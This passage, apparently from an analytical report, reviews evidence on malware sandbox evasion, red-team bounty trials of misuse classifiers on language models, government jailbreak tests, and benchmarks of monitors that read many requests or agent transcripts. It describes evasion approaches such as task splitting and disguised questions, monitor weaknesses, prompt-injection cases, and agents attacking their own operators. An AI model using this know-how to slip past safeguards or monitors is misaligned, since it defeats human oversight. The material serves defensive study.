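| 2011 | Attempts to evade Anubis | 25.6% |
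| 2012 | Techniques against debuggers | 43.2% |
| 2012 | Techniques against virtual machines | 81.4% |
| 2017 | Techniques against tools that insert monitoring code into a program | 15.6% |

The lowest figure covers only techniques designed for one sandbox. The same study found that 12.45% of samples stopped without doing much; they may have recognised the sandbox or just been broken. The highest figure covers any technique against virtual machines, in a collection of only 883 samples. The 2008 study found that 39% of samples hid behaviour from a debugger, but only 4% hid it from a virtual machine. Maffia and colleagues also blame small datasets and unclear methods for the differing figures.

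### Checks that harmless programs make

A program can collect information that would reveal a sandbox without using it for evasion. Maffia and colleagues tested this on 10,000 samples that used the ten most common checks the researchers could manipulate. They ran each sample twice, once with the usual false answer and once with an answer that suggested a sandbox or debugger. A sample that behaved the same way both times probably wasn't using the check to evade analysis.

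| Type of check | Cases with unchanged behaviour |
|---|---|
| The four most common checks | About 92% |
| Free disk space | 33% |
| Amount of memory | 26% |
| Timing of operations | 6% |
| Three checks for debuggers | 4% |

The four most common checks read the clock, the mouse position or details of the processor. Harmless programs also use this information to estimate how long a task will take, open a menu beside the pointer or divide work between processors. Some compilers add such checks automatically, so a program's author may not know they are there.

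Maffia and colleagues left these four checks out of their estimates. The most common one appeared in more than 55% of the programs in every group, including harmless software. If they had counted it, they would have classified most harmless software as evasive. Earlier studies that counted checks without testing their purpose may have made this mistake.

Even the remaining techniques are poor evidence of malice when malware is rare. Suppose a company scans 10,000 programs, of which 100 are malicious, and flags every program that uses one of these techniques. At the 2020 rate, it would flag 40 malicious programs and about 830 harmless ones, so fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. The real share could be lower, because the harmless programs in the study were mostly free or open-source, and commercial games often use anti-piracy software that resists analysis.

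Hiding was better evidence of abuse in Wang and Ma's study of search spam than it is in software, because honest websites had little reason to hide. Before treating hiding as a sign of harm, a defender should find out how often honest users or developers do it. For software, a change in behaviour between environments is stronger evidence than a check of the environment, but detecting it requires a second run.

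### Why checks for virtual machines declined

Between 2016 and 2020, malware checked less often for virtual machines and more often for debuggers. One check for virtual hardware was the most common of its kind in 2016 and 2017, but by 2020 it was no longer among the 20 most common techniques. About 20% of recent evasive samples checked for a virtual machine, and about 80% checked for a debugger.

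Maffia and colleagues suggest that malware authors lost interest in avoiding virtual machines because so many companies now run their servers on them. Malware that refuses to run on virtual machines loses real victims. Cloakers also lose victims when they add filters, but in the malware case the losses grew because victims' computers had become more like sandboxes, without any effort by defenders to disguise the sandboxes.

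The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Malware authors may also have moved to undocumented checks that the tool couldn't detect. Debugger checks rule out fewer potential victims, because few people run a debugger.

Maffia and colleagues conclude that checks for virtual machines are hardly worth countering any more, which seems premature. If 20% of evasive samples still made such checks, those samples were about 8% of all malware in 2020, and a large security company may receive hundreds of thousands of samples a day.

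### How long to watch

Malware can also avoid detection by waiting, which requires knowing only roughly how long the sandbox records. For *Does Every Second Count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) measured recording times by submitting a harmless test program to several analysis services. It ran in 32 companies' sandboxes for between 30 seconds and four minutes. Only four of them shortened the program's pauses.

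Küchler and colleagues ran 100,000 new programs, 86% of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. Most either finished within two minutes or were still running after ten. About 98% of the code that ran during the experiment had run at least once in the first two minutes. Programs kept making system calls after that, but mostly by repeating code they had already run. Among programs that ran for the full 15 minutes, more than 90% of the executed code had run within the first minute.

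Longer recordings didn't help a classifier recognise malware either. Its AUC was 0.968 with one minute of data, 0.967 with two and 0.966 with ten. Küchler and colleagues recommend two minutes for most purposes, with extra time if the monitoring slows the program down. Running more samples is therefore a better use of the same computers than recording each one for longer.

Running malware for two minutes is not enough for every purpose. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment that ran malware for an hour. The first five minutes revealed only 23.6% of the network addresses the malware contacted in that hour. A company that wants to block those addresses needs a longer recording than one that only wants to decide whether the program is malicious.

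The 98% figure also covers only code that ran within 15 minutes. A single run typically executed 10% to 40% of a program's code, and the rest might run only on another day or another kind of computer. The researchers excluded the roughly one-tenth of samples that did too little, and these probably included some that had recognised the sandbox.

Deliberate waiting was uncommon. About 14% of the malicious programs paused at least once using the standard method, but only 3.1% paused for more than three minutes in total and 2.3% for more than ten. Küchler and colleagues estimate that 2% to 3% of samples could completely evade a sandbox that doesn't shorten pauses. Some harmless programs pause too, so a pause alone doesn't show that a program is malicious. A sandbox can easily shorten pauses without determining the reason for them.

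These figures are for malware from 2019 and 2020. If every company adopted a two-minute limit, malware authors would have more reason to make their programs wait three minutes. Küchler and colleagues recommend that companies keep adjusting their settings as malware changes.

### Behaviour on users' own computers

A sandbox operator has to guess what victims' computers are like. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind*, Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues instead studied 7.6 million recordings of programs running on 5.4 million Windows computers, which an antivirus company had collected in 2018. The users had started the programs themselves and agreed to share the data. Nobody knew at the time which programs were malicious, and the researchers identified 2,424 of them as malware the following year.

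The same malware often behaved very differently from one computer to another. The researchers ranked the recordings of each program by how many actions they contained, such as creating a file or changing a setting, and measured the gap between the top and bottom quarters. The median gap was 59 actions for malware and 8 for harmless programs. Harmless programs also tended to reuse file names when they ran again on the same computer, while malware often used new ones.

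Much of this variation had nothing to do with avoiding analysis. One worm did far more on some computers because it exploited a flaw in a particular version of Windows to gain extra privileges, a step it skipped where it already had them. Other malware stopped downloading files when the server it depended on changed. A difference between a sandbox and a victim's computer is therefore weaker evidence of evasion than a difference under replay, where the inputs are the same.

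The variation also makes it risky to write a detection rule from one recording, since the rule may describe something that happens on only a few victims' computers. But file names from three computers were enough to match, on average, 90% of a malware sample's runs, and using more than four added little. A security company could therefore run each sample on three or four different versions of Windows, though its test computers would still vary less than those of real users.

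Recordings from users' computers also have gaps. The study included only programs that had run on at least ten computers, which leaves out malware aimed at a single victim, and it excluded runs that the antivirus software had interrupted. Above all, the recordings capture malware only once it is running on someone's computer, so they can help protect later victims but not the first.

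## Red-team trials of classifiers on language models

A misuse classifier on a language model can act before anyone is harmed, because the provider runs the model and can cut off a harmful answer partway through. The most detailed public tests of such classifiers come from Anthropic, which has paid outsiders to attack several versions. The attackers look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The trials focus on universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the harmful questions in a field, because someone who wants to make a weapon needs answers to many questions.

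### Written rules and two classifiers

A developer needs many labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations to train a classifier. Anthropic's researchers generated most of their examples for *Constitutional Classifiers* from a written set of rules, which they call a constitution. The rules list content to block, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals, and content to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry.

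1. A language model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes questions in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them in known ways.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless text from contractors.
5. They train two language models on the result, one to judge inputs and one to judge outputs.

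If a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples. The list of allowed content is essential for limiting wrongful refusals, because the classifier learns from it where harmless chemistry ends.

The input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers. As the model writes, the output classifier estimates after each token whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore receive text without waiting for a final check. But the system can't take back text it has already sent, so the classifier has to detect harm early.

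### The first bounty trial

Anthropic received 800 applications for its first trial and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To mark the answers, the researchers listed the information that an unguarded model typically gave for each question. An answer passed if it earned at least half of the unguarded model's average score. For most of the trial, participants could learn which of their answers had passed and try once more, which is more help than a real misuser would get.

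The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. The researchers' central estimate is 4,720 hours, based partly on participants' own accounts of their time. Anthropic paid out $95,000. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none had more than five answers as detailed as the unguarded model's.

Requiring all ten answers makes the result depend heavily on the hardest question, which only four reports passed, while more than 30 passed the easiest. The marking was also weak, because the best reports succeeded mainly by making questions look harmless and drawing out very long answers that collected marks. Some passing answers were therefore probably of little use to a weapon maker. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that a software fault had let participants receive up to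 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

The classifiers in this trial refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a more practical version, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not been trained on, while the model without classifiers blocked 14%.

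These two results come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the system that refused 44% of traffic, but the one that added 0.38 points was tested only with automated attacks. This more practical version also covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same methods to the full set of weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

### Judging the answer together with the question

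Further testing showed that a prompt and an answer could each look harmless when classified separately, even if the exchange as a whole was harmful. The January 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaces the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first evaluates the prompt alone, then evaluates each new batch of tokens the model writes, together with the prompt and everything written so far.

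The change needed no special training. Anthropic's researchers gave the whole exchange to their input classifier, which was built from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5. This used about 50% more compute than the old pair of input and output classifiers, in which the output classifier was a smaller model.

To reduce computation, the researchers built a two-stage cascade. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm there only adds some computation. It passed on about 10% of traffic. The cascade used less than a fifth as much computation as the single exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the cascade's computation because it had to process every exchange.

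The final system replaces that first stage with a probe, which multiplies each of the guarded model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

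Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must estimate harm at every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm throughout that paragraph.

The researchers made two changes. First, they averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't stop an answer. Second, they gave each position in the exchange a weight that depends on its averaged score *z*:

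weight of a position = exp(*z*) / sum of exp(*z*) over all positions

A position with a score of 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore give the shared opening low scores with almost no penalty, as long as it gives high scores once the harm appears. A high score anywhere in a harmless exchange brings a large penalty. This suits a system in which a single false alarm ends the answer.

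The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had not used in training. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. Combining the two worked better than either alone. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that the probe picks up evidence that separate classifiers miss. The researchers chose and tested the best mixture on the same exchanges, which slightly inflates the result, but an equal mixture did nearly as well.

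In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The system then bases its decision on a combined score, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. An evader who keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches the classifier, so the probe's sensitivity limits what the whole system can catch.

### Results of the four trials

Anthropic tested the old design and the three newer ones in separate bounty trials, each with eight questions about weapons. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's.

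| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

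The saving in computing is the clearest improvement. The final system costs about one fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier.

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% the researchers measured when they ran their own version of the old design on real traffic. They compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which would be a fall of almost seven eighths, but the first comparison is fairer. The two intermediate systems refused even less than the final one. Apart from the 0.38%, these rates differ by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, and the systems guarded different models at different times, so changes in what users asked could explain some of the differences.

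The refusal rate includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false-positive rate. At 0.05%, a million queries would produce 500 refusals. Calculating the precision requires knowing how many of those refusals went to users seeking help with weapons.

### Does 13 against 2 show an improvement?

The exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per query as the old design, but the counts are small. Suppose the two systems were equally weak. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 24.5% chance of turning up in its trial. The chance that no more than two would do so is

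0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25

A split at least as favourable as 13 to 2 would therefore occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The evidence may be even weaker, because the calculation counts each vulnerability as a separate discovery, although one participant who finds a promising approach can turn it into several.

The later trials add some support. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were as weak as the old design, a result that good would occur about 4.5% of the time. If the final system alone were that weak, a result as good as its own would occur about 15% of the time. Its single vulnerability is compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per million queries, above the old design's 19.

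These comparisons assume that a query took the same effort in every trial, which is doubtful. For the last two trials, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with marking guides. Better pay and preparation should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the low rates are more impressive than they look. But Anthropic also removed the fixed allowance of queries, which may have encouraged people to send more. The final system received 198,000 queries in 1,736 hours, nearly two a minute.

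The time needed to find a vulnerability is another possible measure. Four attacks on the old design got the model to answer all eight questions, and participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The longer time is encouraging, but it comes from a single case. No attack on the final system got answers to all eight questions. However, at the old design's rate, the number of queries made to the final system would have produced only about one such attack on average, and none about a third of the time.

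The researchers also point out that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. This is weak evidence, because the system had only one vulnerability. The quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

A better reason to prefer the exchange classifier is that it addresses a known weakness by examining the prompt and answer together, so it can detect harm that neither reveals alone. It also refused about half as much production traffic as the old pair. It is probably more robust, but the trials can't establish by how much.

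No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether participants in a bounty trial find a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who they are and what tools they have.

### What evasion costs the evader

A successful jailbreak may still give the misuser poor answers. The researchers measured this by applying two evasion methods to Claude Opus 4 while it answered graduate-level science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right, compared with 32.3% under the first method and 49% under the second. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would get 25% right. The first method therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

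This is a cost of the kind that limited Dalvi and colleagues' spammers, who gained nothing from a disguise that stopped the message from selling anything. It matters more for misusers who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, and these are the people a weapons classifier is mainly meant to stop. It also matters more for long tasks. *Constitutional Classifiers* gives a simple model in which a misuser needs detailed answers at every step of a process and gets them 60% of the time. For ten steps, the chance of getting all ten is

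0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

In practice a misuser could ask again or look elsewhere for the missing steps, so the real protection is smaller.

Given the difference between 32.3% and 49%, a defender can't count on the average loss, because evaders will look for the method that damages the answers least. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

In the 2025 trial, the researchers also gave a random sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safety training. Only about 16% produced an answer that passed. Participants had apparently changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that even a fully cooperative model seldom gave the information they wanted. Training the model to refuse reduced the share to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

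### Tests by government institutes

Unlike bounty hunters, who work for rewards that the company sets, government testers choose their own methods and can compare companies. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, described two years of such work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute calls this a 40-fold difference in expert effort and says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

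The 40-fold figure compares only two models, and testers broke the first quickly because they already knew a public method that worked on it. The latest models from different providers took from 30 minutes to five hours to break. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful requests. A developer that reports strong protection against biological misuse may therefore offer very little protection against fraud.

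According to Davies, models have become harder to break because companies have invested in specific safeguards, such as separate classifiers, not because the models are more capable. In data from a public competition, scores on a capability benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies also reported that the AI Security Institute's attacks had grown more sophisticated each time defences improved, and expected this to continue. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

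### A launch, a bypass and a new classifier

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 concludes that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". SC Media reported that the bounty programme behind this judgement drew about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreaks, but they found two that worked only on particular tasks. In a separate test, an automated attacker had up to 400 turns to complete a simple offensive task and could go back whenever the classifiers blocked it. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

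Anthropic acknowledged that the UK institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 during a brief period of testing before the model's launch on 9 June 2026. The company wrote that it probably couldn't prevent such jailbreaks completely. It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale.

Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone.

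The company trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both "extraordinarily strong", but it gives no figures.

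### Counting jailbreaks and judging their severity

Anthropic argued that the Amazon bypass was minor, because less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and could write the same demonstration. A bare count of jailbreaks would miss this. The company has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with its partners. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
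- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily attackers could discover it.

The total determines a level from 0 to 4, with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, it goes straight to level 0. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe over time, even if nobody fixes it, because other tools catch up.

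The scale makes results easier to interpret, but applying it requires judgement, and the developer has an interest in a low score. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers.

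OpenAI's published results are harder to interpret because they give fewer details of the attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, not the separate classifiers that work alongside them. OpenAI also retries jailbreaks from earlier tests to prevent old weaknesses from returning, and it runs new automated attacks, which are needed to show how the model copes with evaders who adapt.

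### When every request is allowed

Fable 5's successor, Claude Fable 5.1, uses the January 2026 design for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic, and a language model examines the traffic it flags. The system usually passes flagged requests to the less capable Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Claude Opus 5 has. Against the automated attacker, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

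Three outside organisations also tested it:

| Tester | What it tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker on 24 pieces of vulnerable code | No working exploits |
| Gray Swan | The same attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on two dual-use questions |
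| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. In one, Fable 5.1 had only found and fixed a vulnerability, which Anthropic permits. In the other ten, the testers split the task into requests that were each defensive or educational on their own. They didn't tell Fable 5.1 the overall goal in these attempts, and the safeguards blocked other requests that stated it. Six of the ten attempts produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one by using a second, less capable model for the harmful steps that Fable 5.1 had not supplied.

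Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve similar results unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. But it doesn't report testing the weaker model alone, which would settle the question. The four successes also took a lot of manual work and applied only to their particular tasks.

Glukhov and colleagues described this problem in theory. Anthropic's rules allow every request that Fable 5.1 answered, so the classifier made no mistake in letting them through.

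## Tests of monitors that read many requests together

When someone splits a harmful task across several requests, each request can be harmless on its own. Glukhov and colleagues argued this in theory, and providers have found it in real cases. A monitor that reads one request at a time therefore can't catch the task, however accurate it is. Stateful monitors store information from earlier requests, but they differ in how much.

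Some monitors store only a single conversation. Others store a selection of the requests an account has sent, and a few compare requests from different accounts, because a misuser can open more than one. A monitor that stores more requests is more likely to have all the parts of a harmful task, but it also stores more harmless requests that look like parts of one.

### Remembering the most suspicious requests

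*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much remembering a user's earlier requests helps to detect misuse. The researchers took hazardous questions that leading models refuse, and questions from a standard test of hazardous knowledge that the same models nearly always answer. They split both kinds into smaller requests and tested whether detectors could tell which requests came from the refused questions. Both sets covered similar subjects, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising the topic.

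| Detector | What it read | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | One request | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on split requests | One request | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on split requests | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One request | 0.71 |
| Llama 3 70B | The user's most suspicious requests | 0.86 |

The standard guard model did little better than chance. Training raised its AUC to 0.76, but the training examples came from the same source as the test, an advantage a real defender would rarely have. Memory added only 0.03 for this small model but 0.15 for the much larger Llama 3 70B, probably because larger models are better at finding a pattern across many requests.

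The simplest memory keeps a user's latest requests. This worked well when about half of the requests were harmful, but harmless requests can push the harmful ones out of memory. Brown and colleagues instead had the trained guard model score every request and kept the highest-scoring ones, up to 30, regardless of age.

Suppose a user sends 400 requests, and 20 of them, evenly spread, belong to a harmful task. The latest 30 requests will contain one or two of the 20. The 30 that a detector with an AUC of 0.76 rates most suspicious will contain about six, assuming that scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. The second model then gets about four times as many requests from the harmful task as it would from the latest 30.

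The advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. If the same 20 requests are spread among 4,000, the 30 most suspicious will again contain only one or two of them, because many more harmless requests get high scores by chance. In the experiment, precision fell for every classifier as the share of harmless requests rose. Harmless users who send thousands of requests cause the same problem, because each of them will have 30 that look odd together.

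This method also needs a stable account to attach the memory to. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a misuser could switch accounts, but point out that switching takes effort and may itself look unusual.

### Reassessing a conversation after every request

A sequential monitor reassesses a single conversation whenever something is added to it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe one that Yueh-Han Chen, Nitish Joshi and colleagues built in 2025. A language model reads all the user's requests so far and estimates the probability that their overall purpose is harmful. The system stops the conversation when the estimate passes a threshold. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues compared ten models in this role. A small model did better than reasoning models, at a fraction of the cost, when its prompt included worked examples or told it to reason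 step by step. Mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the harmful purpose harder to recognise.

Pramod and colleagues got less encouraging results when they reused these instructions with newer models. With worked examples, Google's Gemma 4 gave its maximum score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations, so no threshold could keep the false-positive rate within 10%. Step-by-step reasoning made Gemma write 49 to 80 times as much text and raised its AUC by 0.01 to 0.04, but slightly lowered the AUC of another model, Qwen3.6. A provider would therefore need to retest such instructions whenever it changed the monitor's model.

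Memory helped more consistently. On all nine models that Pramod and colleagues compared, a monitor that read the whole conversation had a higher AUC on split requests than one that read only the latest message, by 0.03 to 0.09.

### When a flag is timely

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues gave a monitor credit for any flag up to the request that made the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that flagged a harmful conversation at the first message got full credit, even if that message contained no sign of harm. Pramod and colleagues wanted to know whether monitors flag a conversation at the right moment.

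The researchers assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. The transcripts include 582 harmful tasks from the earlier study, each split into three to 13 requests, and 583 harmless tasks with several steps. A second version of each harmful task has harmless requests mixed in. Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and made up the tool results, so no agent took any real action. The researchers then tested 17 monitor configurations on the transcripts.

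A monitor's first flag counts as timely if it falls within what Pramod and colleagues call the harm window. The window opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it takes the step that carries out the user's overall goal. In one transcript, the window runs from message 25, when the agent commits to sending a phishing email it drafted at message 14, to message 68, when it emails the stolen passwords to the attacker. Most windows are much shorter, with a median of 10 messages for split requests.

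The table gives results on split requests for four monitors that used Gemma 4, with false positives limited to about 10% of harmless conversations:

| What the monitor did | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag in window, best threshold | First flag in window, threshold fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| Read everything and judged the overall purpose | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
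| Read everything and judged the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 21% |
| Picked out suspicious quotations, then judged those | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 38% |

At best, half of the first flags were timely, with the threshold chosen after looking at the test results. A provider has to choose the threshold beforehand, so the last column is a better guide to what it could expect.

Nearly all the mistimed flags were early. With a threshold set in advance, the monitor that picked out quotations flagged 52% of harmful conversations before the window and 2% after it, and missed 8%. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags from three monitors. Eighteen were on preparatory steps, such as drafting a phishing email, which their definition places before the window. Two were on steps that were already harmful, and one was on a harmless step.

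The timing results are less damaging than they first appear, because an early flag relies on evidence that legitimate users also produce. A provider would rather stop a phisher at the draft than flag them later, since nobody can recall stolen data. But a company's security staff also draft phishing emails, to train their colleagues, so the provider has to know how often the monitor flags such users.

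The monitor that judged the overall purpose scored badly partly because it often flagged the user's request one message before the agent committed to it, which counted as early. Counting only its scores on the agent's messages raised its share of timely flags at the best threshold from 17% to 41%.

The AUC of 0.96 here and the 0.86 in the test by Brown and colleagues don't show which monitors are better, because the tests differed in difficulty. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message had an AUC of 0.90 here, so many steps in these transcripts looked suspicious by themselves. The split questions that Brown and colleagues used were much harder to tell from harmless ones. Pramod and colleagues also added at most one harmless request between two harmful ones, which lowered detection by only one to five percentage points. Their results are weak evidence of how well the monitors would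 detect a user whose harmful requests are scattered among hundreds of others.

### Judging the agent's action

Two of the monitors in the table read the same conversation, but one judged whether the purpose of the tasks was malicious and the other judged whether the agent's latest action was. The choice of question made almost no difference to the AUC on split requests. It made a very large difference on a second set of transcripts, in which a web page, an email or another tool result contained a malicious instruction to the agent.

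The monitor that judged the overall purpose had an AUC of 0.52 on those transcripts, and the one that judged the action had an AUC of 0.985. Every transcript contained the malicious instruction, but in the harmless ones the agent ignored it. A monitor that reacts to alarming text will flag both kinds. A monitor has to check whether the agent obeyed to tell them apart.

The gap is this large partly because of this design. Most harmless conversations in real traffic contain no malicious instruction, so a monitor that looked for one would score higher than 0.52 there. Judging the action is still the safer choice for a provider that wants one monitor for both threats, since it lowered AUC by less than 0.01 on split requests. A monitor that judges the action should also be harder to evade, because the misuser needs the agent to act.

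Pramod and colleagues also used refusals to test whether monitors respond to what the agent does. They copied each of 548 harmful conversations up to a certain point, then had the agent refuse to continue. In one set, the agent refused at the first harmful step and so did nothing harmful. Monitors that judged the action usually gave these copies lower scores than the originals, with AUCs of 0.76 to 0.91 across ten models. But with most models they flagged 28% to 48% of the copies, always because of something before the refusal.

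The monitors that judged the overall purpose did much worse, flagging 82% to 99% of the copies on the nine models with a usable threshold. Most of them gave the refusal itself a score of at least 8 out of 10. An agent that declines because a task looks like fraud has to mention fraud, and the monitors treated this as confirmation of the user's intent.

When a user asks for something harmful but no harmful action follows, whether a flag is a mistake depends on how the provider uses it. Pramod and colleagues count it as a false positive, because there was no harmful action to block and the flag takes up reviewers' time. But a provider that tracks repeat offenders would want to know about the request, so one score can't serve both blocking and tracking well.

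### One correct flag in 1,050

The best results in this test are close to catching 95% of harmful conversations while wrongly flagging 10% of harmless ones. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor with those rates will flag an average of 0.95 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones in every 10,000. About one flag in 1,050 will be correct.

A stricter threshold wouldn't solve this. Pramod and colleagues tried to limit false positives to 2%, but in five of six tests their three main Gemma monitors had no threshold that met this limit, because they gave too many harmless conversations the highest score. Even if a monitor kept its 95% detection rate with a 2% false-positive rate, only about one in 210 flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.01%.

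The test set is also too small to show that a monitor is that accurate. It includes 525 harmless conversations for measuring false positives on split requests. If a monitor flagged none of them, its actual false-positive rate could still be almost 0.6%, and at that rate only one flag in 60 would be correct. Confirming a rate below 0.01% would take more than 30,000 harmless conversations with no false flags.

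A 10% rate is easier to accept if a flag only triggers another check, as in Anthropic's two-stage cascade. But for even half of the remaining flags to be correct, the second check would have to clear 999 of the 1,000 harmless conversations and keep nearly all the harmful ones. The tests of these monitors don't include such a check.

### What fixed transcripts leave out

Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a good result on their transcripts doesn't show how well a monitor would work against a deliberate adversary. The conversations are fixed, but a live misuser whose request was refused could rephrase it, divide the task differently, wait a week or give up. The test can't measure how many misusers would succeed after several attempts, or how much extra effort those attempts would take.

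The researchers did test a limited form of adaptation, in which a language model reworded 40 flagged transcripts of each type, with up to five attempts at each. The model was told where and why the monitor had flagged the last attempt. It never got more than five of the 40 past a monitor. When the monitor that judged actions was set to its 10% false-positive limit, the model got none of the hijacked-agent transcripts and one of the split-request transcripts past it.

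These low figures are weak evidence of robustness, because the language model could change only the words around actions that the agent had already taken. Evaders who can choose the actions succeed far more often. *SLEIGHT-Bench* (Najt et al., 2026), which Pramod and colleagues cite, tested 40 attacks that an AI agent might make against its own operators. With false positives limited to 1%, a monitor using Claude Opus 4.6 missed 20 of them in all ten trials. A person misusing somebody else's agent has less control over its actions than the agent itself does, so the success rate for misuse probably lies between the two results.

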